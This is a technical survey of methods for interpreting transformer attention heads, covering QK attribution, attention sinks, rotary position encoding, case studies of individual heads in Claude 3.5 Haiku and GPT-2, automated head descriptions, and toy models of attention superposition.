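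$$s_{ij} = \sum_c \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, o_c^{(j)}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

UNPACK scores each component by how much its contribution varies between key positions, because a constant contribution has no effect after the softmax. It then assigns credit for the model's answer backwards through heads and MLPs to the input tokens.

All the experiments were on the "Mary" task. In GPT-2 Small, versions that follow only the keys gave the correct name the most credit on 38% to 58% of prompts, excluding the start-of-text marker. Versions that also follow queries and values did so on 98% or 99%. The keys alone therefore give a poor account of what influences a head.

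UNPACK can identify a component that drew a head's attention to "Mary", but not the property the component supplied. Chen and colleagues also had to specify in advance whether to look at queries, keys or values. Without that filter, MLPs and early heads ranked higher simply because so many paths run through them.

### Learning matched pairs from attention patterns

The 2024 project and a later one at Anthropic did train new features, but to reproduce attention patterns. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the main training loss for the query and key dictionaries compares the attention pattern from the reconstructed queries and keys with the model's own. Two further losses use reconstructed queries with the model's keys, and reconstructed keys with the model's queries. Without these, training could rotate all the reconstructed queries and keys in the same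 way, which would leave the attention scores unchanged but make the vectors no longer resemble the model's.

The second stage learns the mask over pairs. If $a_Q$ and $a_K$ are the feature activations at the two positions and $M$ holds the pairwise weights for one head, the score is

$$a_Q^\top (M \odot \text{mask})\, a_K$$

and a zero in the mask deletes a pair. Putting the rebuilt patterns into the model preserved almost all of its performance. That is a weak test, since removing the patterns altogether did less harm than removing other components. The method did turn up matches that nobody had specified, such as a query feature for months with a key feature for numbers that might be the day. The project judged such pairs by reading examples and did not intervene on them.

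Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the second stage with a method they call QK diagonalization. Each query feature can interact with only one key feature, its partner:

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_f a_f(q_i)\, b_f(k_j)$$

With 1,000 features on each side, there are 1,000 possible matches instead of a million. In the first version, each match had rank 1, so $a_f$ and $b_f$ were single numbers. Training adjusts both sets of features until the softmax of these scores resembles the head's attention pattern, and it penalizes using many features at once.

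In April 2025 the team reported that this had not worked well. They found it hard to get the normalized error in the attention patterns down to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features well below $d_{\text{head}}$. An SVD already expresses the score exactly as a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ rank-1 terms, so a decomposition with as many active terms would be no simpler.

In almost every variant, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the net effect on scores, however many features were available. The rest were mostly dead when the team trained on one head. With training on all the heads in a layer, they were active but tended to cancel out, half of them raising scores and half lowering them. The induction features were often readable and matched more than identical tokens. Some matched surnames, and others matched syllables in words that start with C or K.

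The large number of induction features may come from the rank-1 restriction, as Jermyn and colleagues suspected. "Attend to whatever followed this token last time" is one rule, but a rank-1 pair can compare only one property, so the rule needs a separate pair for every kind of token. They turned to pairs of higher rank, which compare several properties at once. Heads may still do much besides induction, because other kinds of match could account for the parts of the attention patterns that the features didn't reproduce.

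### Choosing a method

| Method | Needed in advance | Unexpected matches | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariances | A suspected property, and keys with and without it | No | Exchanging the subspace between keys moved attention, though not all of it |
| SVD of the QK circuit | Only the weights, plus prompts to see which directions are active | Yes, but without labels | None in language models in the alignment study |
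| Masks on singular directions | A task and altered prompts | Yes, within the task | Scaling directions changed the output |
| ACC++ | A prompt, an output to explain and a threshold | Yes, with automatic labels | Removing signals changed performance on one task |
| UNPACK | A prompt, an output and a choice of queries, keys or values | Components only | Knocking out components supported their ratings, but no test of properties |
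| Bilinear dictionaries | Text for training | Yes, but many are opaque | Only of whole patterns |
| QK diagonalization | Text for training | Yes, mostly kinds of induction | Removing features, but only to measure the error in the patterns |

Contrastive covariances give the most direct causal evidence about what a head matches on, but a researcher must already have a property to test. ACC++ labels can supply one, and their weakness matters less if they are used only as suggestions. The researcher could write new prompts that vary only the labeled property, use contrastive covariances to find the corresponding subspace, and check whether exchanging the components in that subspace changes where the head attends.

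Such a check would also help with a problem that Lee and colleagues expect any method without human guidance to face. Two separate matches may make a head attend to the same token, as the "Mary" match and the aunt match both did for "Sue". Examples of where the head attends would then look the same for both matches, and only prompts that contain one property without the other could distinguish them.

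## Competition between tokens, position and attention sinks

QK attribution and most of its alternatives explain attention scores, but a head mixes values according to its attention weights. In the first worked example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 gave weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 2 to all three scores doesn't change the weights. Raising only the second score, from 1 to 3, changes them to about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The first token's weight falls by more than 40%, although its score and every feature pair behind that score are unchanged.

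### Reading a list of feature pairs

For any two key positions $j$ and $m$,

$$\log\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im}$$

so a feature pair that adds the same amount at both positions has no effect on the choice between them. Suppose the first token's score of 3 consists of 2 for being a name and 1 for being an aunt's name. The second token is also a name, so it gets the same 2, but it loses 1 because of some mismatch. A ranked list for the first token starts with the match for names. That match explains why the head prefers the first token to the third, but not why it prefers it to the second. To answer the second question, we have to subtract one token's list from the other's.

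The mismatch at the second token also raises the first token's weight, but it doesn't appear in the first token's list. Without the mismatch, the second token's score would be 2 and the first token's weight would fall from 0.84 to 0.71. Kamath and colleagues can compute such negative terms at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones, so a person has to look for them.

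In some heads, negative terms mostly determine which token gets the most attention. Luger and colleagues tested the head behind the "Ivory Coast" example on 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. They then compared the head's query for each country with its keys for cities, after subtracting the averages. The cosine similarity averaged −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The foreign city therefore gets the most attention because the head lowers the scores of the other cities, and a search for a positive match between the country and the foreign city would find almost nothing.

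Competition can also make gradient-based attribution inaccurate. The gradient of a weight with respect to its own score is $A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})$, which is close to zero when the weight is close to one. With scores of 10, 1 and 0, the first weight is 0.9998 and its gradient is about 0.00017. If one feature pair supplies 9 of the 10 points, the gradient-based estimate of the effect of removing it would be a drop of 0.0015, but the weight would actually fall to 0.42. The integral in ACC++ avoids much of this error because it also covers smaller scores, where the weight is still sensitive to changes in the score.

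### Priority logic

A head can use competition to follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise attend to B". It has to score A well above B, and B well above everything else. Suppose A scores 10, B scores 6 and twenty other tokens score 0. When A is in the text, it gets a weight of 0.98 and B gets 0.02. When A is missing, B gets 0.95. B's score is 6 in both cases, for the same reasons, so explaining how the query and B produce that score cannot alone reveal the rule.

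Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads work this way. They have studied one query and one key at a time, and they point out that this approach would miss any logic based on competition between keys. A direct test would be to remove A from the text and see whether attention moves to B.

### Rules that depend on absence or number

Some effects of competition appear in rules that researchers extracted from GPT-2 Small in 2025 for *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each head, then tried to predict from pairs of input features when the SAE's features are active. The simplest kind of rule, a skip-gram, predicts that an output feature is active if a certain key feature occurred earlier and a certain query feature is active now. One first-layer feature is active mainly on "then" after an earlier "If", and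 a single rule covers most of its behavior.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, although the rules did worse in later layers. The test was lenient because the rules only had to distinguish the texts on which a feature was most active from random texts on which it was inactive. Random texts rarely come close to matching a rule, so the test hardly checks whether the rules are too broad.

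An absence rule adds a distractor to a skip-gram. The distractor is a key feature that attracts more attention than the skip-gram's own key feature but doesn't support the output feature. For example, one first-layer feature is active on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless the address contains "twitter". In the head's weights, "com" matches "twitter" more strongly than "://" (0.097 against 0.079). But attention to "twitter" contributes only −0.007 to the output feature, compared with 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" suppresses the output feature almost entirely by drawing attention away from "://".

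Most features had at least one possible distractor. That count probably overstates how common absence rules are, because one suitable feature among 24,576 is enough, and that feature might never occur in the same text. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram contained a distractor, and the output features were less active in those texts. When the researchers added distractor tokens to the beginning of a text, activity fell further with each copy. This is good evidence that the effect is real, at least in the first layer, where they ran the experiment.

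The researchers also found a few counting rules, such as a feature that tends to be more active when "games" has occurred several times. Softmax attention makes such rules possible because the attention weights of matching tokens add up, so the count is reflected in their total and not in any single pair of positions. If each copy of a word scores 2 and twenty other tokens score 0, one copy gets 27% of the attention, two get 42% together, and three get 53%.

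### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so position is part of the residual stream. Most recent models instead use rotary position encoding, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes as the most common scheme. It changes queries and keys after the head has computed them. The head divides each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair $p$ has its own frequency $\theta_p$, the angle it turns per token. Leaving out the usual scaling, the score becomes

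$$s_{ij} = \sum_p |q_p|\,|k_p| \cos\big(\varphi_p + (i-j)\,\theta_p\big)$$

where $\varphi_p$ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation. Only the distance $i-j$ matters, since both arrows turn by the same amount when the whole text shifts.

The same two features can therefore match at one distance and clash at another. Suppose a feature pair uses a single plane, with $|q_p||k_p| = 4$ and $\varphi_p = 0$:

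| Distance in tokens | Score at 1 radian per token | Score at 0.01 radians per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 4.00 |
| 3 | −3.96 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 3.84 | 3.99 |
| 100 | 3.45 | 2.16 |

We can still split the attention score on one prompt exactly into feature pairs, as long as the pairwise weight includes the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. But a weight computed for one distance doesn't apply to another. The same dependence on distance appears when researchers break down a head's weights instead of its inputs.

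High frequencies make a head sensitive to small changes in distance, while low frequencies let it match content over long stretches of text. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) measured how heads use both in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. They gave models 256 statements about people's favorite colors, followed by a question about one person, and then swapped blocks of the text. A head is positional if its attention stays at the same positions after the swap, and symbolic if its attention moves with the words. They proved that a head can't be both on the same input unless it attends evenly to all earlier tokens.

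In Gemma-2-2B, heads in early layers were mostly positional and later ones more symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues also examined each frequency separately and found symbolic behavior at low frequencies and positional behavior at moderately high ones. At the highest frequencies, some heads scored high on both measures, which means they spread their attention nearly evenly. The pattern also held in models from the Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families. A single head can use several frequencies, and one head in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B combined positional and symbolic behavior.

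Some tasks require attention to depend on both a token's identity and its position. Urrutia and colleagues trained small one-head models to find the last occurrence of a repeated symbol. A model with one frequency failed, but a model with two succeeded, using a frequency of zero to match the symbol and a moderate frequency to track position. The "Aunt Sally" example leaves a similar problem open, because a first name has to attend to the nearest title when the text contains several. The toy result shows that a single head could solve this problem, but it doesn't show that the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku solve it this way.

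There is also causal evidence on retrieval heads, which copy facts from far back in a text. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that these heads read low-frequency planes. In the two models where the researchers removed them, recall fell to chance, while removing comparable random heads had no effect. But the paper cautions that no single law connects frequencies and retrieval across models. *AdaRoPE* (2026) similarly found in a small trained model that the useful frequencies depend on how far back a head has to look.

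### Attention sinks

Many heads give most of their attention to the first token of the text, which is often a special marker with no content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. They found 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

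The usual explanation for attention sinks is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no information to move still has to attend somewhere. If it attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise falls back on the first token, which is the sink. The first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

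Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that one task of this kind requires a sink. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a head gave ordinary tokens a sizeable share of its attention before the trigger, its OV circuit would have to map those tokens to almost zero, and then the head could not average them at the trigger. A one-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. If attention weights don't have to sum to one, a model can solve the task without a sink.

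Experiments on larger models gave consistent results. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models with a gate that scales attention outputs. When the gate depended on the model's current state, sinks largely disappeared and predictions were about as good as before, but strong sinks remained when the gate depended only on the position or the token's embedding. A gate that can switch a head off for a particular context seems to serve the same function as a sink.

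Barbero and colleagues add a reason why having so many heads switched off would help models. Repeated attention blends the tokens' vectors until they are hard to tell apart, and sinks slow this down. As this account predicts, small models trained on longer texts developed more sinks, and those trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost none. The researchers also replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, and the change spread much further when they had removed the start marker. That experiment is less convincing, because some models do badly in general without the marker they were trained with. In one of the team's small models, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

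### How models build a sink

Attention sinks arise in different ways in different models. Heads in GPT-2 have a learned query bias $b_Q$, which adds $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$ to the score of key position $j$ for every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that this term is unusually large at the first position. In the layers they studied, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first token an average attention weight of 0.563. Setting the query biases to zero lowered this average to 0.251. The sink depends on the first token's position rather than on which word it is, since giving that token the second token's position vector lowered the average to 0.017, while deleting its own embedding left the average at 0.561.

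Llama models have no query bias. According to Sun and colleagues, early MLP layers in Llama and Qwen models write enormous values into a few dimensions of the first token's residual stream. Normalization then shrinks the other dimensions, leaving nearly the same vector whatever the token was. Heads can learn to match the resulting, nearly constant key. But these extreme values aren't necessary for a sink. When they trained a model with a different kind of normalization, the largest values fell from 3,818 to 153, but the measured share of sinks rose from 46% to 61%.

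*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can recognize the first position. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is not a mixture of information from several tokens, and later MLPs can detect and amplify that difference. Removing the start marker from Llama 3.1 8B weakened the sink only in the first two layers, but removing it from Mistral 7B reduced the share of heads with a sink from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop in Mistral to its training, in which later tokens could not attend to the beginning of a long text, so the model learned to rely on the marker itself.

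### How sinks mislead

A sink looks like the most important token on an attention map, even though the head moves almost no information from it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) found that setting the first token's value to zero in every head hardly affected performance.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes a competing view, that models use sinks to store information for later. A sink at the first token can't store information from the rest of the prompt, because that token can't attend to anything after itself. Sinks further along, such as punctuation or parts of an image, could still store information from earlier tokens.

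Leaving the sink out of the map can instead make a head that is almost switched off appear to attend strongly to one word. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends keeping only content tokens, because sinks distort any analysis based on attention weights. But if a head gives the sink 0.96 and two words 0.03 and 0.01, dropping the sink and rescaling the rest gives the words 0.75 and 0.25.

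Sinks also change how we should read a QK attribution. If a sink with score $s_0$ is a token's only serious competitor, a token with score $s$ gets a weight of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_0 - s}}$$

When the sink's score is 6, a competing token gets a weight of 0.05 if it scores 3 and 0.95 if it scores 9. A list of sensible feature pairs that add up to 3 would describe a match that the head detects but gives little weight, so it is useful to report each score relative to the sink's.

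A head that acts as a sink on one set of texts may still be useful on others. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time from three models and found that removing those with strong sinks had little effect on scores on a broad test of knowledge. But Ran-Milo describes a head in Llama 2 7B that attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text and becomes active on computer code.

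## Checking one head across ordinary text

The Llama 2 head that is nearly switched off on Wikipedia text but active on computer code would seem useless to someone who tested it only on Wikipedia. A more common mistake is to name a head after its role in one task. For example, earlier work on the "Mary" task had labeled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026) ran this head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

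QK attribution and interventions don't prevent this mistake, because both explain a head's behavior only on the prompts the researcher chose. To find out what else the head does, we have to study it on many kinds of text.

### The HeadVis workflow

HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues at Anthropic released in May 2026, is an interactive tool for examining one head at a time. A typical investigation has four steps:

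1. Choose a head by a summary metric. The induction score, for instance, is the head's average attention weight on the pairs of tokens that literal copying would connect. Other metrics measure attention to the previous token or how widely the head spreads its attention.
2. Read the head's attention patterns on many texts. The tool sorts texts into ten groups by how strongly the head attends in them, so users can look at weak examples as well as strong ones. It skips the first position when it looks for the largest weights, which keeps most attention sinks out of the display.
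3. Plot the head's queries, keys and outputs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which these vectors vary most. Separate clusters in the plot suggest separate jobs.
4. Break individual attention scores into feature pairs, and do the same for the output. This OV attribution lists which features at the attended token produced which features at the query position.

Luger and colleagues treat the PCA plots only as a source of hypotheses. Two clusters may differ in a direction that has no effect on the attention score, or the plot may omit a direction that separates two jobs.

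The metrics need similar care, because a ranking of heads can be repeatable and still depend on the prompts used to produce it. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images as well as text, by scores meant to find "visual heads". Rankings from two random halves of the data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads, but rankings from different types of question shared a median of only 55.

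### Matching by sound, copying literally

The poetry head in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the easiest of Luger and colleagues' four cases. In one text, the head attended strongly from "gleam" to the line break after the rhyming word "dream". This couldn't be ordinary induction, because "gleam" had not occurred earlier in the text.

The matching was inexact, but the OV attribution was the same as in literal copying. A line-break feature at the attended token produced a feature that promotes a line break as the next token. The head predicts that the line will end after "gleam" because an earlier line ended after a similar-sounding word.

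The induction score is too low for such heads because it counts only identical tokens. The team also browsed attention patterns and found heads that match words across languages, pair opposites, connect the first items of two lists, or match "aunt" with "uncle".

### Three jobs and an unexplained cutoff

Anthropic had previously studied another head, in an early layer, for its part in tracking the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, it has three jobs:

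| Where it occurs | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 1000 to 1999, such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776" | "776" | "1" |
| Long words, such as "interpretability", which the model reads as "interpret" and "ability" | "ability" | "interpret" |
| Line breaks | A line break | An earlier line break |

Only the last job involves line width. The three jobs formed separate clusters in the PCA plots of the queries, the keys and the outputs. The researchers had sorted the examples by simple rules about tokens, without using the plots, so the match between the two is evidence for the three jobs. They also found few examples that fit none of the jobs.

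Even so, the researchers could not fully predict the head's behavior. For the years, QK attributions paired a feature for the three-digit ending with a feature for "1", which suggests the head should respond to every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They have no explanation for the cutoff, which had not shown up in either the attention patterns or the attributions.

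A rule that covered all thousand years would be right for 987 of them and wrong for the 13 from 1987 to 1999. It would look almost perfect in a test on random years, but the years it gets wrong are probably common in modern text.

### Several jobs without superposition

The line-width head is polysemantic, as most heads in GPT-2 Small seem to be. If an MLP neuron has several unrelated functions, that implies superposition, because the neuron can write in only one direction, $w$. Suppose it activates with strength 2 both on years and on long words. A later component that reads the direction $r$ receives $2\,r^\top w$ in both cases, so it needs information from other neurons to distinguish them.

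A head doesn't have this restriction, because its OV circuit can write in as many directions as the head has dimensions. It could write information about years in one direction and about words in a perpendicular one, and a later component could then read either kind from this head alone. The line-width head's jobs also start from different kinds of token, so they would rarely compete for attention at the same query position.

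Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition, but they don't know whether superposition is present in this one. They propose splitting the head into three, each with one function, and checking whether the three together reproduce the original output. If they do, that would be more direct evidence of separate functions than clusters in a plot.

### A job that is hard to describe

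The third head had helped the model select the answer it had marked as correct in the question about World War II. But none of the texts where this head attended most strongly were multiple-choice questions, and its attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what it does. The PCA plots showed a continuous cloud without clusters.

Feature attributions were more useful. In one text, the head helped complete code that classifies sentiment, and in another it helped continue a dialogue between two speakers. Each time, the query contained features indicating that the model was about to produce some content, and the key contained features marking that content as relevant. The head then copied the content, but the features differed between the two kinds of text.

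To find out whether these were one job or several, Luger and colleagues compared features after the head's key weights had transformed them:

$$\cos\big(W_K d_f,\; W_K d_g\big)$$

The features closest to "correct answer" were other markers of relevant content. These features are almost perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream, so the similarity comes from the head's weights. The result was the same on the query side. By contrast, the features closest to the year features in the line-width head were all about years.

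Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head probably has a single general job. But features can also end up close together because they never occur in the same text, as noted in the 2024 project on bilinear dictionaries. The multiple-choice query feature never occurs with the sentiment key feature, so several separate jobs could produce the same geometry. A text that combined a multiple-choice question with a sentiment task might help distinguish the two explanations.

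The main obstacle is that "relevant content" is too vague to test, because we could describe any token the head attended to as relevant. With a more precise description, a person or a grading model could check thousands of examples and count the exceptions.

### The odd one out

The fourth head, in the middle layers, attends mostly between places, with some people and sports teams. It does not reliably connect things that belong together. In one text, it attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. In sentences that Luger and colleagues then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

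The systematic test of this pattern used 185 sentences about foreign cities. The success rate was 98%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a cosine similarity of +0.17. The head's weights reverse this relation, giving a similarity of −0.47 between the country's query and the keys of its own cities, which lowers the attention score between them.

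This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the mechanism doesn't fully describe the head. When the researchers returned to ordinary text, they found some examples that had nothing to do with places and others that connected places in the same region, with no odd one out.

The "Ivory Coast" example, in which this head attended to the word "a" in a text about Zambia, was more puzzling. The largest term in the attention score paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambia feature in the key. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with the Zambian capital, Lusaka, reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 for "Zambia".

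To find the earlier head that had written the Zambia feature at "a", the researchers looked for earlier words related to Zambia. The only one was the charity's name, "chikumbuso". HeadVis can rank all the heads by how strongly they attend from one token to another, so the researchers could search for heads that attend from "a" to that name and then check what those heads write.

The mismatch between countries accounts for only part of the attention. When the researchers tried the other 51 African countries in place of Ivory Coast, the median weight was 0.27. The score relative to the rest of the text, $\log\frac{A}{1-A}$ for a weight $A$, is −2.4 for Zambia, −1.0 for the median country and 1.9 for Ivory Coast. A typical foreign country therefore accounts for about a third of the difference in score between Zambia and Ivory Coast, and something more specific must account for the rest.

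The roles are also reversed. In the test sentences, a country attends to the city that doesn't belong, but here the country that doesn't belong attends to a token associated with the main topic. Luger and colleagues regard both as cases of one broader behavior, which is plausible, but a rule based only on the test sentences would not have predicted the attention to "a".

### What a predictive rule needs

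A feature attribution explains a score the head has already produced. A predictive rule has to specify where the head will attend in a new text, using conditions we can check without running the head. For example, we can check whether the current token is a three-digit number and the previous token is 1, but not whether a token is "relevant". If the condition refers to features, like the Zambia feature at "a", we still have to run the earlier layers to check it.

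The rule also has to specify when the head will not attend. Tests of the rule need to include near misses, such as 1987, because random text may contain few of them. They should also include competing tokens. The web-address rule from *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* fails when "twitter" draws the attention away, and examples of strong activity would never show that exception.

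A rule's precision is the share of its predictions that are correct, and its recall is the share of the head's actual behavior that it predicts. If the line-width head's three jobs were equally common, a rule that covered only the years could have a precision close to 100%, but its recall would be at most a third.

One head in GPT-2 Small comes close to having such a rule. According to *Copy Suppression*, if earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing that prediction makes "war" more likely.

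To test the rule on ordinary text, the researchers removed everything from the head's direct effect on the output that the rule doesn't cover. They kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at the current position. From each of these they kept only the part that lowers that token's own logit. If $D_{\text{rule}}$ is the average change in the model's predictions after this filtering, and $D_{\text{all}}$ is the change after ablating the head's whole direct effect, then the share explained is

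$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{rule}}}{D_{\text{all}}} = 76.9\%$$

This is much stronger evidence than a list of good examples, because the test covered ordinary text and measured what the rule misses. But the remaining contributions kept the model's computed attention weights, so the rule predicts which tokens the head suppresses, but not exactly when or how strongly.

### Automatic descriptions

Writing and testing such a rule by hand for every head would take far too long. One way to automate the work is to use the weights. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) does this, estimating which operations a head implements without having to run the model. The estimates don't depend on a choice of texts, but they can't show how often ordinary text triggers an operation.

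Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, used both weights and text to interpret attention heads. They took the top three singular directions for queries, keys and values in every head of Llama 3.2-1B and had a language model describe each direction, so one head can have several descriptions. In one head, a query direction responds to words about festivals, and the paired key direction responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. The head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and removing this pair weakened that attention. Other directions in the same head respond to locations.

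Many other descriptions scored zero when the researchers tested whether each description predicted which texts activate its direction. Cho and colleagues warn that this kind of labeling can produce plausible descriptions of random directions, so even a high score is limited evidence. Each score also covers only one direction, so the scores don't measure whether the whole head attends where the descriptions suggest.

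Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, test exactly that. They show a language model examples of a head's attention and ask it to write a Python program that predicts the full attention pattern from the text alone. Then they compare the predicted pattern $\hat{A}$ with the real one on new texts:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

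A perfect prediction scores 1. If the real weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 and the program puts all the attention on the first token, the score is 0.84/1.15, or 0.73.

The programs written for individual heads averaged a score of 0.46 in GPT-2 and 0.28 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Choosing the best program for each head from the whole collection raised these averages to 0.61 and 0.67. In both models, the best program for a head had nearly always been written for another head. The language model's interpretation of a head's own examples was therefore a poor guide to that head, even when some program fitted it well.

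Many of the programs that fit well simply attend to the first token, and such a program can score high without capturing what the head usefully does. Suppose a head attends entirely to the first token at 95% of positions and does something useful at the other 5%. A program that always attends to the first token would score 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90, without reproducing any of the useful behavior.

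Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by as little as 16%. In TinyLlama, however, the programs did no better than deleting the same heads until about a quarter had been replaced. The researchers conclude that the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, the programs did better than deletion at every level, so they captured something that the models use. All these perplexity tests used simple children's stories like those the programs came from.

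Language models can also run their own experiments. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 tools for viewing attention patterns and patching heads, and asked it to explain heads from six published analyses. Its descriptions often agreed with the published ones, but so did those of a version that was given a fixed set of results and could not run experiments. Agreement was also a questionable measure of success, because Claude could list the heads in the "Mary" circuit and their roles from memory. However, its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise, so it was not relying on memory alone.

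They therefore tried a test that doesn't need published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their QK circuits or their OV circuits should hardly change the model's predictions. On the "Mary" task in GPT-2 Small, the groups of heads from the published analysis scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, while random groups scored −0.28 and Claude's groups averaged 0.03. The test can show that two heads are interchangeable without showing what either does. They ran it on 40 prompts from one task, so heads that are interchangeable there may still differ on ordinary text.

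## Replacing heads with many sparse units

Descriptions of single heads may keep failing because a head is the wrong thing to describe. One head can do several unrelated jobs, as the line-width head does. Several heads may also share one job while each does other work, which is called attention superposition. No single head's attention pattern then shows the shared job clearly. Several teams have therefore trained replacements for attention layers, built from thousands of attention units that are each meant to do one job.

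### How two heads can hold five units

In January 2024, Anthropic described a toy model with five attention units and only two heads to hold them. Each unit $k$ has an attention pattern $A^k$, drawn at random for every example, and a fixed OV matrix $W^k$. The model has to reproduce the sum of what the five units move, with negative numbers then set to zero. It learns only a pair of mixing weights $m_k = (m_{1k}, m_{2k})$ for each unit, which set how much of the unit goes into each head. The same weights mix the attention patterns and the OV matrices. Multiplying out and adding the two heads gives

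$$h_i = \sum_k \sum_l (m_k \cdot m_l) \sum_j A^k_{ij}\, W^l x_j$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the five correct units. In the other terms, the heads attend where unit $k$ attends but move what unit $l$ should move. Ideally $m_k \cdot m_l$ would be 1 when $k = l$ and 0 otherwise. But each $m_k$ is a vector in a plane, where no more than two directions can be perpendicular to each other.

Suppose the five vectors have length one and point in evenly spaced directions. Each then has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two. If the quantities the units move are positive, setting negative numbers to zero removes the −0.81 errors wherever nothing else is written, leaving only the smaller errors. This works best if each OV matrix writes to few dimensions, so that the errors rarely overlap with a correct output. Anthropic's results are consistent with this. The trained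 mixing weights formed a geometric arrangement much like that of features in small networks with too few neurons, and superposition tended to disappear when the OV circuits were dense.

Real heads are more constrained than the toy ones. Five evenly spaced directions require some negative mixing weights, so the mixed patterns contain negative attention, which a softmax can't produce. The toy model also receives its attention patterns instead of computing them from queries and keys.

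### Earlier toy models and a false start

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* had introduced the idea with one-layer transformers trained on rules such as "0 … 1 is followed by 4" and "0 … 2 is followed by 5". One head can't learn both rules without errors, just as it can't learn both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When there were more such rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads, which the team interpreted as superposition.

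Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gave a simpler explanation for a version with two heads. One head attends to the current token and always raises 4 after 1, and 5 after 2. The other attends to the 0 if there is one, and adds nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. Two heads can follow many of these rules perfectly this way, so the model did not need to squeeze many units into a few heads. The researchers were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word. A comment on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, an Alignment Forum post, describes the episode as a cautionary tale in which the model may simply have been running an algorithm that its designers hadn't thought of.

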